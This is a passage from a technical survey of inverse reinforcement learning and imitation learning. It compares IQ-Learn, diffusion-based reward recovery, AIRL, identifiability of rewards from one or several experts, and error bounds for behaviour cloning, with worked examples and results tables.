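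The version of IQ-Learn used for continuous control penalises squared rewards on the learner's data as well as the expert's. Al-Hafez and colleagues show that this minimises a bounded quantity, the chi-squared divergence between the expert and an equal mixture of expert and learner. The bound stops rewards from growing without limit but weakens the penalty for added behaviour. In the tree example, aiming between the two sides gives a lower divergence (0.22) than choosing one side (0.31), so this version favours aiming between them.

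They also show that the objective amounts to regressing the implied reward towards a fixed positive number on the expert's data and a fixed negative number on the learner's. If these numbers are $+1$ and $-1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, every return lies between −100 and 100. Their refinement, LS-IQ, clips the training targets to such limits. It also corrects IQ-Learn's treatment of absorbing states, and LS-IQ's advantage was largest in environments that have them.

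Successor-feature matching is another way to avoid learning a reward. *Successor features* are the expected discounted sums of features from following a policy from a given state onwards, so at the starting state they equal Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations. The learner can directly reduce the gap between its successor features and the expert's, without training an adversarial reward network. Like Abbeel and Ng's method, this doesn't recover the expert's reward.

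### Rewards from diffusion policies

A *diffusion policy* generates an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. To do this, it learns the *score* $\nabla_a \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, the direction in which a small change to the action makes it more typical of the expert. Some methods, such as DRAIL and DIFO, use a diffusion model as GAIL's discriminator, which keeps the adversarial loop. Others use the score itself. For a soft-optimal expert, $\log \pi_E = Q - V$, and $V$ doesn't depend on the action, so

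$$\nabla_a \log \pi_E(a \mid s) = \nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

Supervised training on demonstrations therefore reveals how $Q$ changes with the action, but leaves an unknown constant in every state.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* that the scores an ordinary network estimates need not be the slope of any function, so they could imply that action 1 is better than 2, 2 better than 3, and 3 better than 1. Their method, EnergyFlow, prevents this by learning a function that assigns a single number to each state and action, and using that function's slope as the score. On five simulated manipulation tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark, its average success rate was 93.8%, compared with 91.2% for a standard diffusion policy and 69.8% for IQ-Learn.

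For two of these tasks, they also trained new policies using the learned number as a reward. Policies trained on the raw number plateaued early. Subtracting its average over random actions in each state brought success close to that of a hand-designed dense reward. But the method assumes a soft-optimal expert, and Ji and colleagues note that an error in the state constants can change which policy is best over several steps.

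### Recovering the reward in separate stages

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, estimate the missing constants and then compute a one-step reward. Their method, LFIRL, trains each part once:

1. Train a diffusion policy, fit $Q$ so that its slope matches the score, and estimate $V$ from $Q$.
2. Add a constant to each state, chosen to keep the implied rewards small and the value of absorbing states at zero, and then re-estimate $V$.
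3. Fit a reward network to $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$ on recorded transitions.

The experiments covered three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a hand turning a pen and an arm pushing a T-shaped block. The table compares each learned reward with the true reward on the same state-action pairs, averaged over the six tasks. It also gives the training time for the kitchen.

| Method | Linear correlation | Rank correlation | Hours, kitchen |
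|---|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| Zeng and colleagues' likelihood method | 0.69 | 0.72 | 18.4 |
| DIFO | 0.68 | 0.76 | 7.4 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.74 | 9.6 |
| DRAIL | 0.63 | 0.71 | 3.3 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 0.64 | 13.7 |

IQ-Learn's average is far below the linear correlation of 0.99 that Garg and colleagues reported on Hopper, so a good result on one robot is weak evidence about other tasks. LFIRL requires a soft-optimal expert, an accurate diffusion policy and recorded transitions from a reference policy. Its results worsened as Chen and colleagues removed demonstrations. The constants in step 2 also come partly from a preference for small rewards, which the demonstrations can't confirm.

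*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes this kind of choice explicit. Its method, GenPQR, first fits a classifier that predicts the expert's action, giving $u = \log \pi_E$. The analyst then picks a reference policy $\mu$ and states its average reward $g(s)$ in every state, for instance by declaring that doing nothing earns zero. Repeated regressions solve

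$$Q(s,a) = u(s,a) - g(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',\,a' \sim \mu}[Q(s',a')],$$

and the reward is $Q(s,a)$ minus its average under $\mu$, plus $g(s)$.

In the earlier stop-or-go example, the expert goes on 80% of the time to a second state with two equally likely actions. Suppose we declare that stopping and one of the second state's actions earn zero. The classifier gives $\ln 0.2 = -1.61$ for stopping, $\ln 0.8 = -0.22$ for going on and $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for each later action. The $Q$ value of going on is then $-0.22 - 0.69 = -0.92$, which is 0.69 above that of stopping. GenPQR therefore assigns a reward of 0.69 to going on and zero to both later actions. The earlier analysis assumed that going on earned nothing and assigned the same 0.69 to the second state. Both rewards fit the behaviour perfectly, so which one the method returns depends on what the analyst declares.

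The experiments compared GenPQR with an older method, DeepPQR, which needs one action with a known reward and learns part of its solution only from data where the expert took that action. In a simulated environment with 40 actions, DeepPQR's mean squared error in the reward rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. Besides the declared average reward, GenPQR needs a known temperature and data covering whatever the reference policy would do. It also needs an expert that takes each action at least some of the time, since the logarithm of a probability near zero is hard to estimate.

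The declared average affects predictions the reward is used to make about behaviour after the environment changes, but not comparisons between policies in the original environment, where $\log \pi_E$ already serves as a reward.

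## Recovering a reward that carries over to new environments

If an expert is soft-optimal, the log-probabilities of its actions form a reward that explains its behaviour perfectly. But this reward reflects only which actions the expert prefers, not what it wants to achieve with them, so it can mislead in a new environment where the same actions have different consequences. To recover a reusable reward, a method has to avoid rewards that depend on the original environment in this way.

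### Potential shaping

Pick any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called a potential. *Potential shaping* replaces the reward with

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, the potentials cancel just as the soft values did in the likelihood, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the optimal policy stays the same. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this is the only kind of added reward term that preserves the optimal policy for all transition probabilities.

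Suppose cells 0, 1 and 2 lie in a row. An agent can press "left" or "right", and stays put if it presses towards a wall. Each step in cell 2 gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the cells' potentials are 0, 1 and 2.

| Cell | Action | Next cell | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | right | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | left | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | right | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
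| 2 | left | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | right | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |

Always pressing "right" is optimal under both rewards. From cell 0, where the potential is zero, its return is 8.1 under both.

Suppose that the controls are swapped, so that "right" moves the agent left. If we still use the last column as the rewards for actions, pressing "right" in cell 0 keeps the agent there and earns 0.9 at every step. No reward in the column is higher, so the agent never leaves. The original reward depends only on the cell, so it still leads the agent to cell 2.

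Shaping does no harm in a new environment if we recalculate it from the new next states. Writing the shaped reward as a function of only the state and action is a mistake, because the reward then depends on where the action led in the original environment. A method that learns a separate reward for every state-action pair can make this mistake, and we couldn't detect it in the original environment.

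### What a soft-optimal expert reveals

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a soft-optimal expert whose policy is fully known. Their formula has the same form as the one Shehab and colleagues use for rewards that change over time. For any function $v(s)$, and with a temperature of 1, exactly one reward makes $v$ the expert's soft value and $\pi$ its policy:

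$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Two rewards that explain the same policy therefore differ only by potential shaping, averaged over next states. The row of cells has six unknown rewards. The policy supplies one independent probability per cell, three in total, so three numbers remain free, the values $v(0)$, $v(1)$ and $v(2)$. More demonstrations don't help, because the policy alone doesn't show how much of $Q$ is immediate reward and how much is the value of what follows.

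This is the best case, since it assumes we know the policy in every state. In states the expert never visits, we don't even know the action probabilities, so the demonstrations don't constrain the reward there at all. Szot and colleagues (2023) found in *BC-IRL* that rewards from earlier IRL methods overfit to the demonstrations even when the task was just to move a point to the centre of a plane.

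Restricting the reward to depend only on the state removes much of the ambiguity. When we compare two actions in the same cell, the cell's own reward cancels, leaving

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{right} \mid s)}{\pi(\text{left} \mid s)} = \gamma\,\big[V(s_{\text{right}}) - V(s_{\text{left}})\big],$$

where $s_{\text{right}}$ and $s_{\text{left}}$ are the cells the two actions lead to. With the original controls, a soft-optimal agent presses "right" 67% of the time in cell 0 and 85% of the time in cell 1. Taking the log-odds and dividing by 0.9 gives $V(1) - V(0) = 0.79$ and $V(2) - V(0) = 1.94$. Substituting these differences into the soft value equation gives cells 0 and 1 equal rewards and makes the reward of cell 2 higher by exactly 1. This is the true reward, up to a constant.

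The calculation works because the comparisons between actions connect all three cells, but such comparisons don't always connect every state. Suppose four cells, numbered 0 to 3, form a ring, and the agent must step one way or the other on every turn. It can reach only odd cells from an even cell and only even cells from an odd one, so no comparison between actions connects an even cell to an odd one.

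Suppose cell 1 of the ring has a reward of 1 and the other cells have a reward of 0. Potentials of 0 on even cells and 1 on odd cells add 0.9 to the even cells' rewards and subtract 1 from the odd cells'. The rewards for cells 0 to 3 become 0.9, 0, 0.9 and −1, which still depend only on the state and produce the same behaviour. But if the agent later becomes able to stand still, it will wait in cell 1 under the true reward and in cell 0 or 2 under the altered one.

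Cao and colleagues show that a deadline can also resolve the ambiguity if the reward doesn't change over time. If we know the payoff at the end, we can infer how the actions' immediate rewards differ from the expert's last choice, because no later choices affect it. We can then use earlier choices to infer how much the expert values each next state. In the row of cells, three decisions starting from cell 0 are enough to determine even an action-dependent reward up to a constant. However, we need to know the policy at each of the three decisions separately, which takes many demonstrations.

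### How adversarial IRL separates reward from shaping

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial IRL (AIRL) to recover a reward that would survive a change of environment. They started from the GAN-based method of Finn, Christiano and colleagues but classified single steps instead of whole trajectories:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The algorithm trains only $f$, because the learner's policy already gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. As in the trajectory version, the learner maximises its return under $f$ plus an entropy bonus.

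When the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, as in GAIL. But here it can only do so if $\exp f(s,a) = \pi_E(a \mid s)$, so $f$ still contains information about the expert after training has converged. For a soft-optimal expert,

$$f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

This quantity is the *advantage*, which measures an action's value relative to the state's value. It is also the reward we get by setting $v = 0$ in Cao and colleagues' formula.

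The advantage is a valid reward in the original environment but transfers poorly. For the row of cells, it gives "right" −0.40 and "left" −1.11 in cell 0, and it also favours "right" in the other two cells. An agent that maximises this reward ends up in cell 0 when the controls are swapped.

Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s).$$

The function $g$ is the reward to keep. The function $h$ absorbs the shaping, and the user discards it after training. They prove that $g$ equals the true reward and $h$ the expert's soft value, each up to a constant, under four conditions:

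- the true reward depends only on the state;
- each action has one certain outcome;
- all states are *linked*, meaning that chains of states with a common predecessor connect them;
- training reaches the optimal $f$.

The proof uses the same comparisons as before. The optimal $f$ is $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. For the split version to equal it after every action, $h$ and $V$ must differ by the same amount in all the states reachable from $s$ in one step. The difference is therefore the same in any two states connected by a chain of links. The row of cells satisfies the condition, but the ring doesn't, because its even cells aren't linked to its odd ones. If outcomes are random, $f$ is only a noisy, single-sample estimate of the advantage.

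Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under all the transition probabilities considered. They prove that a state-only reward is disentangled for every environment if it explains the expert's policy in an environment with linked states and the true reward is also state-only. They also state the converse, that only state-only rewards can be disentangled for every environment. The converse is too strong if rewards may depend on the next state, because potential shaping in its original form preserves the optimal policy in every environment. The proof's counterexample is a reward that depends on the action, as in the row of cells.

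### Mazes, ants and standard benchmarks

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where any action in state 0 gave a reward of 1. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when the learned reward could depend only on the state, but it learned a shaped reward when the reward could also depend on the action.

They then tried two transfer tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze. The way around a wall was on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the second, a simulated four-legged ant learned to run forwards, and in the test its two front legs were shrunken and disabled. The table gives average returns over five runs.

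| Method | Reward depends on | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| GAIL's policy, reused | No reward | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy from the true reward | | −8.5 | 315.5 |

AIRL's learned reward transferred only when it depended on the state alone. In the maze, this reward performed nearly as well as the true reward, while the action-dependent rewards sent the point along its old path, which was now blocked. With the state-only reward, the disabled ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, whereas the original ant had run sideways, but it scored only 41% of what the true reward achieved. Zeng and colleagues' likelihood method later scored higher on a disabled ant, using a state-only reward and no shaping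 term, so the restriction to states may matter more than the adversarial training.

AIRL and GAN-GCL are harder to compare than they appear from the table. In the maze and ant tasks, AIRL's reward term was linear, while GAN-GCL used a neural network, so the two methods searched different reward classes. GAN-GCL also performed poorly on four standard tasks that involved no transfer. Each method had 50 demonstrations, and the scores are again averages over five runs.

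| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL, state and action | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

With action-dependent rewards, AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL. Restricting the reward to states lowered the score only slightly on Swimmer but halved it on Half-Cheetah. Someone using AIRL may therefore have to choose between copying the expert closely and learning a reward that transfers.

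AIRL, like GAIL, trains its discriminator against the current learner. Its final reward may therefore no longer penalise mistakes that earlier learners made, and a new policy trained from scratch on that reward could repeat them. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

### Disputes over when AIRL's rewards transfer

Several later studies found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly, even when soft actor-critic (SAC) replaced the original policy optimiser. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend SAC for imitation but argue that it spoils the reward. In their derivation, a reward learned with SAC contains the extra term

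$$\gamma\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a' \mid s')\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on SAC's entropy bonus. This term depends on the policy for the original environment, so it doesn't belong in a transferable reward.

The term appears because their derivation assumes that the expert maximises ordinary return while the learner also receives an entropy bonus. In Fu and colleagues' proof, both receive the bonus, so the term cancels. The derivation is therefore a reason to match the learner's entropy bonus to the expert's behaviour, but it doesn't show that SAC is unsuitable for every expert.

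Zhang and colleagues also show that linked states aren't enough when outcomes are random. In their example, a middle state leads to itself or to either of two dead ends, each with probability one third. All three states are linked, but if no action changes these odds, we can't infer from the expert's choices how it values one dead end relative to the other.

They propose a different condition, that $P - I$ has rank $|\mathcal S| - 1$ and the discount factor is close to 1. Here $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. This condition rules out the example with two dead ends, but it doesn't guarantee a unique reward. In the ring of four cells, an expert that steps either way with equal probability gives $P - I$ the required rank of 3, but we can still raise the even cells' rewards and lower the odd cells' without changing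 behaviour. Averaging over the expert's actions to form $P$ discards the comparisons between actions that identify a state-only reward.

In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue that the rank condition almost always holds in large environments. They model an unknown transition matrix as random and prove that, as the number of states grows, exactly one singular value of $P - I$ is zero while the others approach 1. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states matched this result. In such a matrix, nearly every state can lead directly to nearly every other, which isn't true of a maze or a walking robot. The result also has the same weakness as the rank condition.

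They conclude that AIRL's framework is sound and attribute the poor transfer to unstable training. They argue that SAC's reuse of experience from old policies makes its updates too variable to recover the reward accurately. Both papers recommend recovering the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's experience, and then using SAC to train a policy in the new environment. They report better transfer from this combination in tests that included more complicated mazes and an ant with legs twice as long. The combination may well be useful, but neither explanation for its success is established.

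### Watching experts in more than one environment

Instead of assuming that the reward depends only on the state, we can observe the same preferences in two environments. Each environment gives its own version of Cao and colleagues' formula, with its own policy and unknown values, and both must produce the same reward:

$$\log \pi_1 + v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')] \;=\; \log \pi_2 + v_2(s) - \gamma_2 \mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')].$$

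Each state-action pair gives one such equation, and each state has two unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is unique up to a constant if only constant changes to the values keep the two sides equal. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this condition in terms of shaping, as a requirement that no non-trivial potential in one environment has the same effect on the reward as a potential in the other.

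*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a test that a computer can run. The coefficients of the unknown values form a matrix, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank $2|\mathcal S| - 1$. For the row of cells, observed once with normal controls and once with swapped controls, the rank is 5, as required. The shaped rewards fit the first expert's behavior perfectly, but under them the second would linger in cell 0, which it doesn't do.

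Two experts in the same environment can also be enough to recover the reward if one is more patient than the other, because they discount future rewards differently. Rolland and colleagues show that this works under the same condition that makes a state-only reward identifiable from a single expert. That condition holds for the row of cells but not for the ring.

The matrix had the required rank in all 100 random environments tested, each with 18 states and five actions, and on a 100-cell grid where the experts' moves had different amounts of noise. These tests assume known transition probabilities and expert policies. When these are estimated, the matrix can have the required rank but be so close to losing it that small errors in the policies cause large errors in the reward.

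In some environments, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. Suppose part of the state, like the weather, changes in a way that nothing else affects. Adding a penalty for every rainy day changes no decision, because a driver can't influence the rain. We therefore can't infer from drivers' choices how much they dislike rain itself, even if we observe them in many climates.

That ambiguity is harmless as long as the driver still can't control the weather. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test, which checks whether every reward that fits the observed experts also leads to the optimal policy in a particular new environment. In a grid where wind pushed the agent around, the reward remained ambiguous no matter how many experts they added. But with four experts, each facing a different wind pattern, the inferred reward produced the right policy under new wind patterns.

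They found the same in a financial model of a firm choosing how much to invest as its productivity varies randomly. With two experts, the matrix had rank 552, well short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. Yet any reward that fitted both experts would have predicted the firm's behaviour when the productivity shocks were 15 to 30 times as large. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment made it fully identifiable.

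### Choosing which environments to use

Demonstrations usually take a lot of effort to collect, so it matters which environments the expert demonstrates in. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or starting position, but someone has to operate the robot for every demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a method that chooses which environment from a fixed set the expert should demonstrate in next. The method is for rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

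For each environment, the method calculates how strongly a small change in each combination of reward weights would affect the soft-optimal policy. If a change has no effect, demonstrations there can't reveal it. The method works in two phases:

1. Collect demonstrations from each environment in turn until the reward estimate is reasonably accurate.
2. Choose the environment that would provide the most information about weights that are still uncertain, collect a demonstration there, update the reward and repeat.

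Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the largest loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects the bound only through the length of the first phase. If most environments are redundant, taking them in turn wastes demonstrations, while the active method can concentrate on the few informative ones.

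The tests used random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations, taken from a set of ten environments or from only one of them. The table shows the largest loss in return across 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly different" sets, rewards transferred about equally poorly between any two environments, while the "unevenly different" sets mixed similar environments with unusual ones.

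| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, both phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL's reward from one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

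When the environments in a set differed from each other by similar amounts, most of the improvement came from using several of them, and choosing which ones to use added little. The choice mattered more when the differences were uneven. When IRL learned a separate reward for every state-action pair from a single environment, it did worse than copying the expert's actions. So an inferred reward doesn't always transfer better than a policy, even when the expert is exactly soft-optimal.

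In a set of 100 small mazes with three possible goals, active choice without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that the reachable cells all have the same reward.

The version without a first phase did best in these tests, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee requires a first phase whose length depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues instead set the length to a third of the demonstrations. All their environments had few enough states to list, and the expert's temperature was known.

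For an environment outside the available set, the bound on the loss has a second part that more demonstrations can't reduce. It comes from combinations of reward weights that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the available ones. Learning about them requires adding an environment in which they change what the expert does.

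## How the classic, likelihood and adversarial objectives compare

All these methods start from demonstrations, but they assume different things about the expert, need different access to the environment and produce different results.

| | Classic | Likelihood | GAIL-type | AIRL-type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the expert | Optimal, or simply worth matching | Soft-optimal | None needed to match behaviour | Soft-optimal |
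| Reward class | Mostly weighted sums of known features | Any adjustable function | Any function, with a penalty | State-only reward plus a shaping term |
| Knowledge of the dynamics | Transition probabilities or a simulator | Transition probabilities or samples | Samples | Samples |
| Inner computation | An optimal policy for each new reward | A soft-optimal policy for each new reward, or one step towards it | One policy update per classifier update | One policy update per classifier update |
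| What comes out | A reward, or a policy whose weights may be wrong | A reward and its soft-optimal policy | A policy | A policy and a reward meant to transfer |

Whether a method is practical often depends on its inner computation. Rawat and Rust estimate that one round of value iteration takes roughly as many operations as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For a town of 1,000 road segments with three turns each, that is 3 million operations, unless the solver makes use of each turn leading to only one segment.

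### One objective, several settings

Most of these methods optimise some version of the min-max objective that Ho and Ermon wrote in terms of costs. In rewards, and without their penalty, it is

$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big[\max_\pi \big\{J(\pi, r) + \beta H(\pi)\big\} - \hat J_E(r)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward class, $\beta$ is the weight on causal entropy, and $\hat J_E(r)$ is the average return of the demonstrations under $r$.

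With $\beta = 0$, the objective does not exclude the zero reward. But if the policy is chosen before the reward, the solution is the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, as in Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.

A positive $\beta$ makes the zero reward a poor answer. For the expert who picks route A over route B 80% of the time, with $\beta = 1$, the objective is 0.69 at the zero reward. It falls to 0.50 at the maximum-likelihood answer, where A's reward is $\ln 4$ higher than B's. GAIL's classifier penalty shrinks this gap in reward, so the equivalence between likelihood and min-max IRL doesn't extend to the costs GAIL learns.

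### When likelihood and min-max IRL agree

Without GAIL's penalty, maximum likelihood and min-max IRL have the same solutions for any positive $\beta$ when data is unlimited. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the two methods also agree exactly on a finite set of demonstrations if every action's outcome is deterministic.

The proof applies the earlier cancellation of soft values to a single recorded trajectory, which leaves a term for luck. With $\beta = 1$, a fixed starting state, a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the result is

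$$\underbrace{-\sum_t \log \pi_r(a_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{likelihood loss}} = \underbrace{V_r(s_0) - \sum_t r(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{min-max loss}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \Big(V_r(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V_r(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t]\Big)}_{\text{luck}}.$$

The last sum compares the states the expert reached with the average of what its actions could have led to. There is no difference between them if outcomes are certain. When outcomes are random, the differences cancel over unlimited data, but usually not over a finite set of demonstrations.

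The soft value $V_r$ is a convex function of the reward, so the min-max loss is convex too. The luck term subtracts an average of soft values, which can make the likelihood loss nonconvex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with a two-step problem. An agent in room X can walk to room Y, or take a gamble that leaves it in X or moves it to Y with equal probability. It can then take the prize in its current room, or decline it for a reward of zero. In the only demonstration, the expert gambles, lands in Y and takes the prize.

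| Prizes in X and Y | Min-max loss | Luck | Likelihood loss | Probability of the recorded choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 | 27% |
| −1 and 3 | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 | 19% |
| −4 and 2 | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 | 23% |

The middle row, the average of the other two, has the lowest min-max loss of the three but also the lowest likelihood. If X holds a bad prize, gambling looks unwise, and the expert's lucky arrival in Y doesn't make the choice to gamble more probable.

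The reward in this example is linear in the two prizes. Zeng and colleagues' result that the likelihood is concave for linear rewards therefore holds for unlimited data, but not for every finite dataset. Their algorithm avoids this problem in practice because, on a finite dataset, it updates the reward using the gradient of the min-max loss rather than that of the exact likelihood.

The min-max loss is easier to minimise, but it uses the expert's recorded return without correcting for luck, which adds noise to the estimate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find that maximum likelihood is at least as accurate in large samples when the reward class contains the expert's reward, and that the two are equally accurate when outcomes are certain. They leave open whether any algorithm can match maximum likelihood's accuracy in random environments without an impractical search.

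### How quickly the error falls

Earlier guarantees for IRL bounded the error by a quantity that shrank like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the number of demonstrations $n$ and grew with the square of the task's length. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of $1/n$ for rewards that are weighted sums of features. At that rate, making the error bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many demonstrations, rather than a hundred times as many.

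The error in their result is the amount by which the KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions exceeds the smallest divergence the reward class allows. The squared error in the reward weights also falls like $1/n$, when changes in the weights are measured by their effect on behaviour.

For routes A and B, there is one weight to learn, and the expected divergence after $n$ trips is about $1/(2n)$, which is 0.005 after 100 trips and 0.00005 after 10,000. Over the same range, the typical error in A's reward falls only from 0.25 to 0.025, because the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Each additional decimal place of accuracy in the reward therefore requires a hundred times as much data.

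The guarantee holds even if the expert never visits some states, or if no reward in the class explains its behaviour exactly. It requires enough demonstrations, and it covers only the combinations of weights that affect behaviour.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that if the environment is deterministic and the reward class contains the expert's reward, no estimator can reduce the squared error in the weights faster than $d/n$. This lower bound matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors. In stochastic environments, randomness can leave a gap between the two bounds.

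### Copying errors in long tasks

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that a cloned policy's mistakes can compound, and gave a bound on the total loss that grows with the square of the number of steps.

Suppose a learner has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and from its first mistake onward it loses one unit of reward per step. It loses 4.9 on average over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, nearly four times as much. If it recovered immediately after each mistake, it would lose only 0.1 on average over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

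This calculation holds the error rate per step fixed. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead bounds the chance that a cloned policy makes a mistake anywhere in a trajectory. Until the first mistake, the learner and the expert visit the same states, so this chance is the same whether it is measured on the expert's trajectories or the learner's. Drifting into unfamiliar states therefore adds no further penalty to the bound.

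For a deterministic expert, cloning by maximum likelihood loses at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability $1 - \delta$. Here $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, one of which must be the expert's. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 10% of $R$, however long the task is. If each step can earn up to one unit, $R$ equals the number of steps, so the bound grows linearly with the length of the task instead of quadratically.

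Foster and colleagues used behavior cloning to imitate experts on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider. As predicted, with rewards rescaled to the length of the task, the loss didn't grow as the task got longer.

The quadratic dependence returns in two cases. If the learner needs a separate policy for every step, the number of candidate policies grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the expert acts partly at random and can earn reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed for a given total loss can grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method can avoid this second case in the worst case, even if the learner can query the expert during training. The usual IRL model falls into the second case because it assumes a soft-optimal expert, which always acts partly at random. Cloning can still achieve linear dependence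 if no single action matters too much.

The result for deterministic experts also treats any difference from the expert's action as a mistake, which suits a game with a few buttons better than a robot with continuous movements. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues showing that a cloned policy's error can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of steps when actions are continuous. This helps explain how cloning can fail on simulated walking robots despite the more favourable theory.

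### Cloning as inverse reinforcement learning

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that behavioural cloning is itself a form of min-max IRL. Take a candidate policy $p$ and use its log-probabilities as the reward, $r(s,a) = \log p(a \mid s)$. At the last step, the soft value of each state is

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp\big(\log p(a \mid s)\big) = \log 1 = 0.$$

The same calculation gives a value of zero at every earlier step. The soft-optimal policy for this reward is therefore $p$ itself, and the min-max loss is $-\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid s_t)$, the loss cloning minimises. Since every value is zero, the luck term is also zero, so the two methods agree on any dataset, even in a random environment.

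The min-max game therefore gives no statistical advantage on its own. If IRL needs fewer demonstrations than behavioral cloning, it must be because its reward class allows fewer policies or because it uses the environment.

A class of rewards with $d$ weights and a class of policies with $d$ weights have the same error rate, $d/n$, if each contains a good description of the expert and outcomes are certain. The better method is then the one whose class describes the expert with fewer weights. In the town of 1,000 road segments, a table of turning probabilities for every destination is a thousand times as large as a table of rewards, so at this rate it would take roughly a thousand times as many trips to learn. Cloning does better if the expert follows a simple rule that no reward in the class can explain, such as always turning right when in doubt.

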